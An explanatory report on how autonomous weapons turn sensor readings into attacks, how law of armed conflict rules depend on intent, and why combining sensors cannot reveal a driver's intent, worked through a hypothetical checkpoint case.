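# Human control of autonomous weapons targeting when sensors detect events but not intent

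## From sensor reading to attack, and where people decide

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies and armies have had simple versions for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and governments are now arguing over rules for the newer ones. All of them depend on sensors such as radars, cameras and heat detectors, which can register physical events such as a missile launch, a vehicle moving along a road or a person carrying a rifle. Sensors can't measure intent, which is what a person or crew aims to do, such as whether the person with the rifle means to attack, surrender or guard a farm. A person or software has to infer intent from conduct and context, and a human overseer at a screen often has little more to go on than the readings the machine already has.

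### A truck at a checkpoint

In a hypothetical case, a pickup truck drives towards a military checkpoint on a country road at night. The soldiers there have a radar, a thermal camera that forms a picture from heat, and a gun on a motorised mount that software can aim. Five questions come up before anyone or anything fires.

The radar picks up an echo and the camera a warm patch, so something is there, though it could still be a cow. Its length, its outline and the hot engine at the front suggest a pickup. It is harder to tell whose it is, because insurgents, farmers and the army's own local allies may all drive the same model. A friendly vehicle may carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, but a farmer's truck has none, so the lack of a reply shows only that no working transponder answered. The vehicle has not slowed at the warning sign. It is 300 metres from the barrier and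 travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, so it will get there in 18 seconds if it keeps that speed.

A suicide bomber would keep coming, but so would a driver whose brakes have failed, who has not noticed an unlit barrier, or who mistook the warning shots for an ambush and is trying to escape. The vehicle's continued approach alone does not show what the driver intends.

The truck's presence, type and movement are physical facts that a better sensor or a closer look would settle. Ownership is mostly like that too, although a heat sensor cannot detect a driver's allegiance. The driver's aim is a state of mind, and two drivers with opposite aims can produce the same speed, heat and path up the road. A driver can also change his mind 50 metres from the barrier, while the type of truck stays the same. The law of armed conflict does not always require knowing the driver's aim, but when the truck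 might belong to anyone, the lawfulness of firing can depend on that aim.

Militaries are joining more and more sensors into networks and combining their readings into single estimates, a technique called data fusion. The case for human control of autonomous weapons depends a good deal on whether data fusion can supply the judgement about intent that human oversight needs. If part of that judgement stays missing, the case also depends on how well people can make up for it by approving each attack, by watching the system and stopping it, or by setting its limits before launch.

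### How a signal becomes a target

The radar's receiver registers some energy even when the road is empty, because of noise in its electronics and stray reflections from rain and the ground. Its designers therefore set a threshold. Only a reading above it produces a detection, which is the system's report that something is present or has happened.

Choosing a detection threshold means trading false alarms against misses. In a made-up example, radar readings from an empty road scatter around 0 and readings from a truck scatter around 2, both in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1, about 16 per cent of empty-road readings cross it (false alarms) and about 16 per cent of truck readings fall short (misses). Raising the threshold to 2 cuts false alarms to about 2 per cent, but the radar then misses half the trucks. Lowering it to 0 reverses those figures. To reduce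 both errors, engineers have to reduce the overlap between the two curves, for instance by averaging several readings. If the noise in each reading is independent, averaging four of them halves the standard deviation, and a threshold at 1 then gives about 2 per cent of each error.

Whether a false alarm or a missed threat matters more depends on the consequences, and engineering can't settle that judgment. A ship's crew facing missiles will accept many false alarms. At a checkpoint on a road that families use, a false alarm may lead to an attack that kills a family. Someone usually makes this judgment long before a truck approaches the checkpoint.

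Next, software links successive detections into a track, the record of one object's position and movement over time. It predicts where the object will be at the next sweep, looks for a detection near that spot, and corrects its estimate of position and speed. If the truck passes behind a barn, the software may start a new track on the far side with no history, and if two vehicles cross, it may swap their tracks.

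A classifier then compares the object's shape, heat pattern or motion with patterns from known examples and attaches a label with a score, such as "pickup truck, 0.93". The score measures how closely the object resembles known pickups and does not indicate who is in the cab. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) dated automatic target recognition to the 1970s and found that its performance still fell off quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather.

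An autonomous weapon adds one more step, the match with a target profile. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British weapons policy group Article 36, defines the profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives as examples the shape, speed, or infrared or radar signature of a military vehicle. Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, points out that a profile can also describe a person's movement. He concludes that the vehicle or the victim, not the user, triggers the strike.

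For the gun at the checkpoint, the profile might be a vehicle within 100 metres that is heading for the barrier at more than 40 kilometres an hour after a warning light has flashed. A sensor can measure all of these conditions, but it can't measure the driver's intent, so the profile uses speed and distance as proxies. Whoever wrote the profile has in effect decided that anyone who drives this way is an attacker, including a driver whose brakes have failed.

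On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's summary of a New York Times investigation, human operators directed the drone towards the station, and onboard software then picked the exact object to hit, which investigators believe was a set of propane tanks. The wreckage held a small Nvidia computer and what appeared to be visual recognition software. The account relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. If it is right, the software recognised an object but did not assess who was standing near the tanks or why.

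### What counts as an autonomous weapon

There is no single accepted definition of an autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, starts from the complaint that nobody can agree on one. Three wordings matter most in practice. One is in the US Department of Defense's policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Another is in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The newest is paragraph 25 of a report that a UN group of governmental experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari quotes and analyzes that paragraph in a 2026 post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

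| Source | What the thing is | What it does | Whose intervention is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, 2023 | "A weapon system" | Once activated, "can select and engage targets" | "an operator", meaning a person who operates the weapon or its platform |
| ICRC, 2026 | "weapon systems" | Once activated, "can select and engage one or more targets" | Any human |
| UN expert group, 2026, in EJIL: Talk! | "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | Is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result | "a human being operating the system" |

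The American text previously used the term "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the latest edition drops the word "human", but that edition defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make little difference.

The definitions all address who picks the particular thing that gets hit. The directive's glossary is the most exact. An operator selects a target by picking an individual object or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks. Picking a general class, or even a particular model of tank, does not qualify. So an officer who tells the gun to stop any pickup that runs the barrier has described a class of vehicles and has not selected the truck now coming up the road. If the gun then fires on its own, it is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It is also one under the ICRC's definition, because the user of such a weapon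 does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The ICRC notes that some of these systems are simple and contain no artificial intelligence.

The UN wording covers only lethal systems, whereas the American directive also applies to non-lethal force. The UN wording also adds the verb "identify". Delegations argued over that verb in September 2025, when the chair's draft still read "select and engage", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a Reaching Critical Will newsletter that follows the talks. On a strict reading, the extra verb narrows the class of weapons covered, since a weapon that chooses among objects a person has already identified might fall outside it.

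The phrase "operating together", by contrast, could broaden what counts as part of a weapon, and it matters more for sensor networks. Earlier drafts spoke of "functionally integrated" components, which Sari says suggested that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. The group's chair said that the new phrase means the same thing, which Sari reasonably doubts. In a network, one sensor may find a candidate target, another node may confirm it and a third may fire. These roles can change with the circumstances, so people can't always say in advance which combination of parts makes up the weapon. A roadside camera that could send data to the gun at the checkpoint might count as part of the weapon.

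The American wording may change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive. The new text was still not public in late September, according to *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo.

Decision-support systems propose or rank targets but apply no force themselves. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists them separately from autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems. If the software at the checkpoint outlines the truck in red and recommends firing, and a soldier pulls the trigger, the software is decision support. Connecting the same radar, classifier and threshold directly to the gun would create an autonomous weapon. The system can make the same mistake about the truck in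 both cases, but with decision support a person can catch it before firing if they have enough time and information.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually classify autonomous weapons by how much control a human has over attacks. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody steps in after activation. Boulanin and Verbruggen credit this scheme to a 2012 report by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch.

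Existing weapons include examples of each. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones have a human in the loop. The operator picks the incoming aircraft and gives the order to engage, and the drone can then guide itself in, according to the country's defence ministry, as reported by Outlook India. Air defence guns have a human on the loop when a crew supervises them but they fire by themselves because an incoming missile leaves people no time to respond. Loitering weapons, which circle over an area until a target turns up, can work with nobody in the loop. People still have some control over these weapons because they set the area, the loitering time and the category of target in advance, as Boulanin and Verbruggen found.

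These labels are useful but have no agreed legal meaning. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the US directive was reissued in 2023, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in US defense policy and that the policy did not require one. The directive's own categories match the labels only roughly. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon is close to a human on the loop. A "semi-autonomous" weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, which sounds like a human in the loop. But the category includes "fire and forget" missiles that may lock on to a target only after launch, and nobody approves the attack in the last seconds of flight.

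Official usage has since become looser. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised American targeting doctrine in which "human in the loop" means that a human initiates actions. The doctrine also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", which leaves open which decisions are critical.

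At the checkpoint, the labels describe when someone has to decide about the driver. A soldier who must approve the shot has at most 18 seconds, and the gun does not fire if he cannot decide. A soldier with a veto has the same 18 seconds or fewer, but the gun fires unless he stops it. Where the profile is the only control, an officer made the decision that afternoon by choosing a speed and a distance, before the driver arrived.

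## When the lawfulness of an attack depends on intent

The officer who set the gun's speed and distance that afternoon also decided, perhaps without noticing, that the army may lawfully shoot anyone who drives at the barrier in that way. Some targets, such as an enemy tank, are lawful whatever the people inside intend. But a farmer with a rifle is a lawful target only while he takes part in the fighting, and the rifle alone doesn't show that he is taking part.

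Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, but many of its targeting rules also bind states as customary law, which comes from what states do because they believe the law requires it.

### Objects and what people do with them

Article 52(2) of the Protocol sets two conditions for attacking an object, and both must hold. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated this as the generally accepted definition of a military objective when it reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, according to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*. A burnt-out tank is still military equipment,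 but hitting it again usually fails the second condition because the army gains nothing by it.

An attacker has to establish different facts depending on whether an object qualifies as a military objective by nature, location, use or purpose. If the object is military by nature, such as a missile, a tank or a warship, the attacker only has to recognise it. A bridge or a mountain pass can qualify by location if troops have to cross it. Use means what people are doing with an object now, as when a platoon sleeps in a school. Lawyers take purpose to mean intended future use. If a navy plans to turn a car ferry into a troop carrier next month, the ferry may already be a military objective today. The evidence for that plan would be a contract, an order or an intercepted call, which a camera trained on the ferry could not provide.

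An object's use can change faster than an attacker's information about it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to ordinary service, and so becomes a civilian object again, before the strike. The ICRC considers mistakes of this kind much less likely with objects that are military by nature.

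In the first hours of the 2026 war with Iran, an American air strike killed almost 170 people, most of them children, at a school in Minab, in the south of the country. Iran's military had once occupied the building. RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* reports that the US government had intelligence that the building had since become a school, but defense officials said this never reached the strike's planners. The planners needed to know the building's current use, not anyone's intent, so a network that delivered the existing intelligence to them might have prevented the attack.

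### Soldiers, fighters and civilians

Members of a state's armed forces are generally lawful targets because of their status. An attacker may shoot at them while they sleep or retreat, and need not establish what they were about to do. Medical and religious personnel are exceptions, as is anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

Members of armed groups such as insurgents are harder to identify. In its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities, the ICRC treats people as members of such a group if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning that fighting is their lasting role, and they lose civilian status for as long as they keep that role. A state's own law determines who is in its army, but Maddocks points out that armed groups have no equivalent formal basis for membership. Their members may live among civilians and wear no uniform, so an attacker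 has to work out what a person does for the group. A member can also leave without announcing it, by moving away and going back to ordinary life.

Civilians are protected from direct attack "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. Someone who fires at a patrol loses that protection while doing so and regains it afterwards. Lawyers call this the revolving door. Critics find it galling, but the ICRC defends it as a deliberate part of the law, because a civilian's past conduct does not reliably predict what he will do next. A database record that a man has shot at patrols three times does not make him a target while he is ploughing, unless he has taken on a lasting combat role. Under the ICRC's guidance, the revolving door does not apply to members of armed groups, because they could otherwise fight at night and be protected while they farmed during the day.

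### Three tests for taking part

Under the ICRC guidance, a civilian's act counts as direct participation in hostilities only if it meets three tests: threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus.

To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity or, failing that, to kill, injure or destroy people or objects protected from direct attack. The harm need not happen, so planting a bomb that fails to go off still counts. The act does not have to be violent either. Clearing the enemy's mines or passing the position of troops to an attacking force is enough, but refusing to act as an informant is not.

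Direct causation means that the harm follows in one causal step, either from the act itself or from a specific coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. A lookout at an ambush qualifies even if the ambush would have worked without him. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives the same load from a factory to a port is not, even though the two trucks would look much the same on a thermal camera. Both trucks are lawful targets, but an attacker who strikes the one going to the port has to count the driver's likely death as harm to a civilian.

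The third test, belligerent nexus, requires that the act be intended to cause the required harm in support of one party to the war and to the detriment of another. A gunfight between police and bank robbers doesn't meet this test, even in a war zone. Nor do civilians who shoot at marauding soldiers to stop a rape or a murder. Otherwise, victims of an unlawful attack would become lawful targets as soon as they resisted.

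Under the guidance, this test depends on the objective purpose of the act, as shown by the design of the act or of the operation it belongs to, and not on the actor's state of mind. One reason is that motives are no use for split-second decisions, since the experts whom the ICRC consulted agreed almost unanimously that nobody can reliably determine a civilian's motives during military operations. The other is that civilians lose protection because of the military danger their act presents, not as a punishment. This danger is the same whether a man plants a bomb out of conviction or because insurgents have threatened his family, and even a child who presents it can lose protection.

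The guidance allows exceptions. If insurgents have hidden a remote-controlled bomb in the pickup without the driver's knowledge, he keeps his civilian protection, and soldiers deciding whether to stop the truck by force have to weigh his death as a civilian death. The same exception covers people whom fighters physically force to act as human shields.

Timing also complicates the judgement, because preparing for a specific attack, travelling to it and returning from it all count as direct participation. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for tomorrow's raid qualifies, while moving bombs between depots for unspecified later use does not. Someone walking home from an ambush remains a lawful target until he has separated himself from the operation, for instance by hiding his weapon and resuming other activities. Whether an attacker may shoot a man with a rifle at the edge of a field can therefore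 depend on where the man was an hour earlier. Continuous tracking would provide evidence of this that a single image could not.

The guidance is the ICRC's interpretation and does not bind states. Krebsbach (2017) defends the American approach in *Totality of the Circumstances* and objects that the guidance gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity, and so recognises too few acts as direct participation. A broader standard would let armies attack more civilians, but they would still have to interpret conduct to tell participants from bystanders.

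### Surrender and wounds

Article 41 protects three groups of people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight: those in the enemy's power, those too wounded or sick to defend themselves, and anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Killing or wounding a combatant who has surrendered is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court, and the customary rule applies in civil wars as well as wars between states, as the Geneva security-governance centre DCAF explains.

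The treaty rule on surrender refers to intention, but only an expressed intention counts. A soldier who has privately decided to give up but is still aiming his rifle remains a target. *Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* reviews state practice and proposes a three-stage test. First, the person must perform a positive act that clearly shows he no longer means to fight. Second, it must be reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect the opposing force to notice the offer. Third, he must submit unconditionally to his captor's authority.

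The lawfulness of attacking someone who is surrendering depends largely on whether the attacker could reasonably be expected to notice the surrender. A white cloth is a familiar sign of surrender, but a thermal camera does not register colour, so the cloth may look like any other. Taken alone, this standard would favour an attacker with poor sensors, who could miss more surrenders without breaking the rule. The separate duty to do everything feasible to verify a target works against this.

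A fighter does not surrender just by leaving. The ICRC guidance treats a fighter's return from an attack as a military withdrawal, during which the enemy may still lawfully shoot at him. If a camera recorded a man lowering his weapon and walking away, the footage alone would not show whether he was surrendering or withdrawing.

Wounds can be hard to identify from sensor data, even though they are physical. A camera can show that a soldier is lying on the ground and has not moved for two minutes, but he may be unconscious or hiding behind the only cover available. If he moves a hand towards his belt, he could be reaching for a bandage or a grenade.

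### Hostile intent in American rules of engagement

Soldiers mostly work from rules of engagement, the military orders that tell them when, where, how and against whom they may use force. These rules may be stricter than the laws of war but must never be looser. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) stressed this after defense secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed "stupid rules of engagement" in March 2026. The American baseline is still the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005), according to *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026). Much of that document is secret, but the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for US military lawyers, gives its main definitions.

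A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against them. Both definitions also cover force that would impede the forces' mission. A soldier at any level may judge whether force is imminent, based on all the facts known at the time. Under the definition, "imminent" "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

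American troops may fire in self-defence in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. They should try to calm the situation first if time permits, though the rules do not require it. Their response may be more intense than the threat, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what they need to respond decisively.

Targeting by status, by contrast, does not require threatening conduct. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, American units may attack its members unless they are surrendering or unable to fight because of wounds or sickness. If the soldiers at the checkpoint knew that the driver belonged to such a force, they would not need to work out why he hadn't slowed down. But they would have to identify him correctly, and if they couldn't, they would still have to predict what he would do in the next 18 seconds.

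The ICRC's experts agreed that "hostile intent" is a technical term from rules of engagement, not the laws of war, and generally thought it unhelpful or even dangerous to use it in defining direct participation in hostilities. A civilian who shoots at soldiers to stop them looting his house shows hostile intent and commits a hostile act in the American sense, but he is not taking part in hostilities. A soldier under fire from him may still have a right of self-defence, but that does not make the civilian a lawful target for the rest of the army.

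Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) drew on dozens of interviews with military personnel and other experts, and found the American definition of hostile intent vague and too broad. The definition states what "imminent" doesn't have to mean but sets no outer limit in time. The clinic counted 2,050 civilian deaths in Afghanistan from 2008 to 2013 in three kinds of operation that often involve judgments of hostile intent, about 70 per cent of the civilian deaths caused by the Afghan government's side. Its yearly figures, which come from the UN mission there, add up to 1,513 deaths in air strikes, 332 in searches and night raids, and 205 in "escalation of force" incidents, typically at checkpoints and around convoys. No public report shows how many of these people died because somebody misread their intent, so the total is an upper bound at best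 for those operations. Gaston (2017) describes Afghans whom soldiers killed for coming too close to a convoy, for running away when foreign troops approached, or for tending irrigation ditches and crops.

### When the attacker is in doubt

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who cannot tell whether someone is a civilian or a combatant must treat them as a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether the enemy is making military use of such an object, the attacker must presume that it is not. Under the ICRC guidance, an attacker who cannot tell whether a civilian's conduct amounts to direct participation in hostilities must also presume that it does not.

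The rule for objects has gaps, which Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, describe in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The presumption concerns only an object's use, not its location or purpose. On their reading, it also leaves out means of transport, because these are not ordinarily devoted to civilian ends alone. That would exclude the bus, which seems harsh for a vehicle full of commuters.

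Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough for the rule to apply. Britain applies it only when there is "substantial doubt". The ICRC accepts that a targeting decision cannot meet the standard of a criminal trial, and says the required certainty should depend on the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm a mistake would cause.

The United States long rejected any such presumption. From 2015 the Pentagon denied in its Law of War Manual that customary law contained one, and objected that it would demand "a degree of certainty that would not account for the realities of war". The manual's drafters also feared that enemies would exploit it by hiding among civilians. The Pentagon reversed its position on 31 July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they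 are military objectives. In *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), the department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, said this is a legal duty that does not stop commanders from making timely decisions in good faith.

Nasu and Watts think the revision went too far. The Protocol's rules apply only once there is doubt, while the new American presumption applies from the start of every decision, as though soldiers should assume everything around them is civilian until something shows otherwise. In another post in the *2023 DOD Manual Revision* series on the same site, a lawyer who used to advise on targeting raises the more practical objection that some doubt almost always exists and the manual does not specify how much certainty overcomes the presumption. The objection is fair, though the old text didn't specify this either. A commander can work with "good faith"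 and "information available at the time", but software that fires by itself needs a threshold, and neither the treaty nor the manual provides a number for one.

### How much the law leaves to interpretation

Some of these rules make intent look like a smaller problem than it did at the checkpoint. Belligerent nexus depends on the objective purpose of an act. A surrender counts only when somebody expresses it. For American troops, hostile intent must be demonstrated. A defender of autonomous weapons could therefore argue that no lawful attack requires knowing anyone's private thoughts, and that a sensor that records conduct records everything that matters legally.

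This is nearly right as a statement of the law, with narrow exceptions. An object's purpose depends on what somebody plans to do with it, and the driver stays a civilian because he doesn't know about the bomb. But "conduct" covers more than the movement, posture and heat that a sensor records. Under the ICRC guidance, decision-makers judge whether a civilian's conduct, together with the circumstances at that time and place, can reasonably appear to be an act in support of one side against the other. They must rely on objectively verifiable facts, but the relevant facts may lie outside the camera's view.

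One of the guidance's examples contrasts refugees who fill a road while fleeing a battle, holding up an army, with civilians who fill a road to delay government troops while insurgents get away. Only the second group's conduct has a belligerent nexus. The two crowds could cause the same delay and look identical from the air. To tell them apart, an observer would want to know where the people came from, whether there was fighting behind them, and whether they tried to make way when the soldiers asked.

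A man digging beside a road at dusk may be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. Someone who knew that the village gets its irrigation water that evening would understand at once why he was digging. The Harvard clinic found that this sort of knowledge matters, and some of the soldiers it interviewed wished their training had covered common local behaviour rather than social etiquette. The checkpoint, then, mostly lacks context, which is easier to get than knowledge of what someone is thinking. The argument from conduct is right to that extent, but a person at the controls will not necessarily have the context. Human soldiers made the mistakes in Afghanistan, sometimes while looking directly at the people they shot.

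The six cases below begin with attacks whose lawfulness hardly depends on intent. No one's state of mind could change whether it is lawful to shoot down an incoming missile, and a tank crew's intent matters only if they try to surrender. With the bus, the main difficulty is out-of-date information. With the three people at the end, even a perfect view of what is happening might not settle whether an attack is lawful.

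| Case | What decides whether an attack is lawful | What a sensor can settle | What a sensor cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | It is a military objective by nature | Its speed, course and likely point of impact | Whether somebody launched it by mistake, which does not affect the right to shoot it down |
| Tank | It is a military objective by nature | Its type, position and movement, and sometimes whose it is | Whether the crew wants to surrender, unless they show it |
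| Bus carrying troops | Its use at the moment of the strike, or its intended future use | That it is a bus, where it goes and, with an unbroken view, who gets on and off | Who is aboard after a gap in the view, and what the army plans to do with it tomorrow |
| Farmer with a rifle | Whether he is taking a direct part in hostilities, or has a lasting combat role in an armed group | That a person is there, probably with a rifle, and where he is pointing it | Whether he is guarding his crops or waiting for a patrol |
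| Wounded soldier | Whether his wounds leave him unable to defend himself, and whether he avoids any hostile act | That he is lying down, and whether he moves | Whether he is helpless, taking cover or pretending |
| Person with raised hands | Whether he is clearly expressing an intention to surrender, and not fighting or trying to escape | The position of his arms and, with a good enough view, whether his hands are empty | Whether he means to surrender, is calling for help or is setting a trap |

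## What combining and networking sensors can and cannot show

Connecting the checkpoint to more sensors could provide context that it lacks. A drone could have followed the pickup since it left its village, a listening post could have intercepted the driver's phone calls, and a database could show that the same truck goes to market every Thursday. Data fusion combines this information into one estimate. Each new reading usually improves an estimate of the truck's location, but it may add a great deal or almost nothing to an estimate of what the driver intends to do, depending on what the sensor recorded.

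### From readings to a threat assessment

Before software can combine readings from two sensors, it has to convert both to the same clock and map. The pickup covers almost 17 metres a second at 60 kilometres an hour, so a camera clock that is half a second out misplaces it by about 8 metres. A camera misaligned by one degree adds another 5 metres of error at a range of 300 metres.

The next step is association, or working out which readings belong to the same object. The software compares each reading with a predicted position, much as it does when building a track from one radar. Whether the two match depends on how uncertain both are. A reading 10 metres from the predicted position is a good match if the uncertainty is 20 metres, but probably comes from something else if the uncertainty is 2 metres. Association is easy on an empty road and hard in a crowded street, where a wrong match can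 attach one driver's history to another driver's car.

The software combines the estimates only after that. Suppose the radar puts the truck 300 metres from the barrier with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the camera puts it at 320 metres with a standard deviation of 20. The usual method weights each reading by one over the square of its standard deviation, so the radar counts four times as much as the camera. The fused estimate is 304 metres with a standard deviation of about 9, which is more precise than either reading alone. The army can check the method in advance by parking a truck at a known distance.

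Engineers commonly describe the whole process with a model that the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence research body, proposed in the 1980s. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025) calls the model the de facto standard. The extended version of the model has six levels.

| JDL level | Task | At the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clean up raw signals | An echo above the threshold and a patch of heat |
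| 1 | Estimate each object's position, movement, type and identity | A pickup 304 metres out, moving at 60 kilometres an hour, with no transponder reply |
| 2 | Relate objects to each other and to their surroundings | The pickup has passed the warning sign, and a second truck has stopped a kilometre behind it |
| 3 | Estimate what may happen next and what it would cost | The pickup may carry a bomb and could reach the barrier in 18 seconds |
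| 4 | Adjust the sensors and the processing | Point the camera at the cab |
| 5 | Fit the system to the person using it | Choose what the soldier's screen displays |

Measurement gives way to interpretation roughly between levels 1 and 2, although identifying an object, at level 1, already involves some of both. At level 2, software may correctly report that a second truck has stopped a kilometre back, but calling that truck an escort is an interpretation. Level 3 requires predicting what the driver will do, and therefore assuming something about his aim. This level, now called impact assessment, was originally named threat assessment, as Steinberg notes in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*. *Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness* (2018) describes threat assessment as inferring "a conditional or counterfactual situation", such as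 what would happen if the soldiers held their fire.

A label such as "pickup truck, 0.93" comes from level 1 and a label such as "hostile, 0.93" from level 3, but the two can look alike on a screen. The level names are also ambiguous. Passmore, in *Reclassifying Fusion*, counts at least ten naming schemes in use at the same time. Depending on the scheme, "Level 2" can mean assessing a situation, merging features from several sensors or merging their decisions. A company that offers an army level 2 fusion may therefore be offering a good deal of interpretation or none.

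### How much agreement is worth

Armies trust a report more when several sensors agree on it. How much more they should trust it depends on how rare attackers are and how the sensors go wrong.

Suppose that one in every hundred drivers who approach the checkpoint at night means to attack it. Before any sensor reports, the odds that a given driver is hostile are 1 to 99. Suppose also that each sensor, together with its software, raises an alarm for 90 per cent of attackers and 10 per cent of everyone else. An alarm is then nine times as probable if the driver is hostile as if he is not, and this figure of 9 is its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

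new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each independent alarm

If 100 of 10,000 drivers are attackers, a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time picks out 90 of them, along with 990 of the 9,900 other drivers. The odds that a driver who sets off the alarm is an attacker are therefore 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 per cent. The probability is low because innocent drivers far outnumber attackers. If a second, equally accurate sensor also raises an alarm, the odds are 81 to 99, or 45 per cent. With a third they are 729 to 99, or 88 per cent. This large improvement is the mathematical case for fusion, and it depends on the sensors' errors being independent.

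This assumes that the sensors make mistakes independently. Once we know whether the driver is an attacker, one sensor's alarm must not make another's more likely. Three cameras that run the same classifier, trained on the same pictures, may all mistake the same farm sprayer for a rocket launcher. If they share every error, three alarms provide no more evidence than one, and the probability that the driver is an attacker stays at 8 per cent.

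Most real sensors fall in between, and even a small shared error limits how much their agreement can raise the probability of an attack. Suppose something fools every sensor at once for 2 per cent of innocent drivers, perhaps because they carry fertiliser in a type of truck that insurgents favour. Even if every attacker triggers a unanimous alarm, at least 2 per cent of innocent drivers do too, so the alarm's likelihood ratio can't exceed 50 and the probability of an attack can't exceed 34 per cent. Adding more sensors with the same weakness wouldn't raise these limits.

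### Why better sensing runs out

Replacing these sensors with perfect ones would remove their errors but still would not reveal a driver's intent. Suppose the sensors detect, without error, whether a driver slows for the barrier. If 90 per cent of attackers fail to slow, and so do 30 per cent of other drivers because the sign is badly lit, attackers are three times as likely to fail to slow. Among 10,000 drivers, 100 of them attackers, 90 attackers and 2,970 other people would fail to slow, so about 3 per cent of those who failed to slow would be attackers.

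A sensor that registers only people's driving can never have a likelihood ratio above 3, so one with a ratio of 9 must be detecting something that distinguishes attackers from other people better than their driving does.

In the driving example, the sensors can also share an error that engineers can easily miss because the equipment is working properly. Suppose each sensor classifies the driving correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent noise. An engineer who tested them on the road would find no correlation between their mistakes about driving. But a man whose brakes have failed will tend to set off all of them, correctly, because he isn't slowing down. Their alarms are therefore strongly correlated as evidence about his intent. Software that treats the alarms as independent evidence becomes more confident with each one, although additional alarms should hardly change its estimate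 of his intent.

| Sensors that all report a driver failing to slow | Correct probability that he is hostile | Probability if software wrongly treats the reports as independent evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 12% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 98.5% |

The general rule behind this is a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. It applies when one thing affects a third only through a second, as when a driver's intent affects his behaviour and his behaviour affects the sensor readings. The theorem uses mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another on average:

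information about intent in the readings ≤ information about intent in the behaviour

Fusing the readings is another processing step, so it can't add information about intent either. In the checkpoint example, a perfect view of the driving removes on average only about 14 per cent of the initial uncertainty about the driver's aim, and a real sensor removes less.

The theorem still allows a high limit when the behaviour is distinctive. If a man leans out of the cab and fires a rocket at the barrier, his behaviour may be a thousand times as likely from an attacker as from anyone else, and the probability that he is an attacker rises to 91 per cent even from odds of 1 to 99. The limit applies to people too, so a soldier who watches the same driving on the same screen can learn no more from it than ideal software could. He may still judge better than the software if he knows something that isn't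 on the screen, for instance that the brakes on the old market trucks often fail on that hill.

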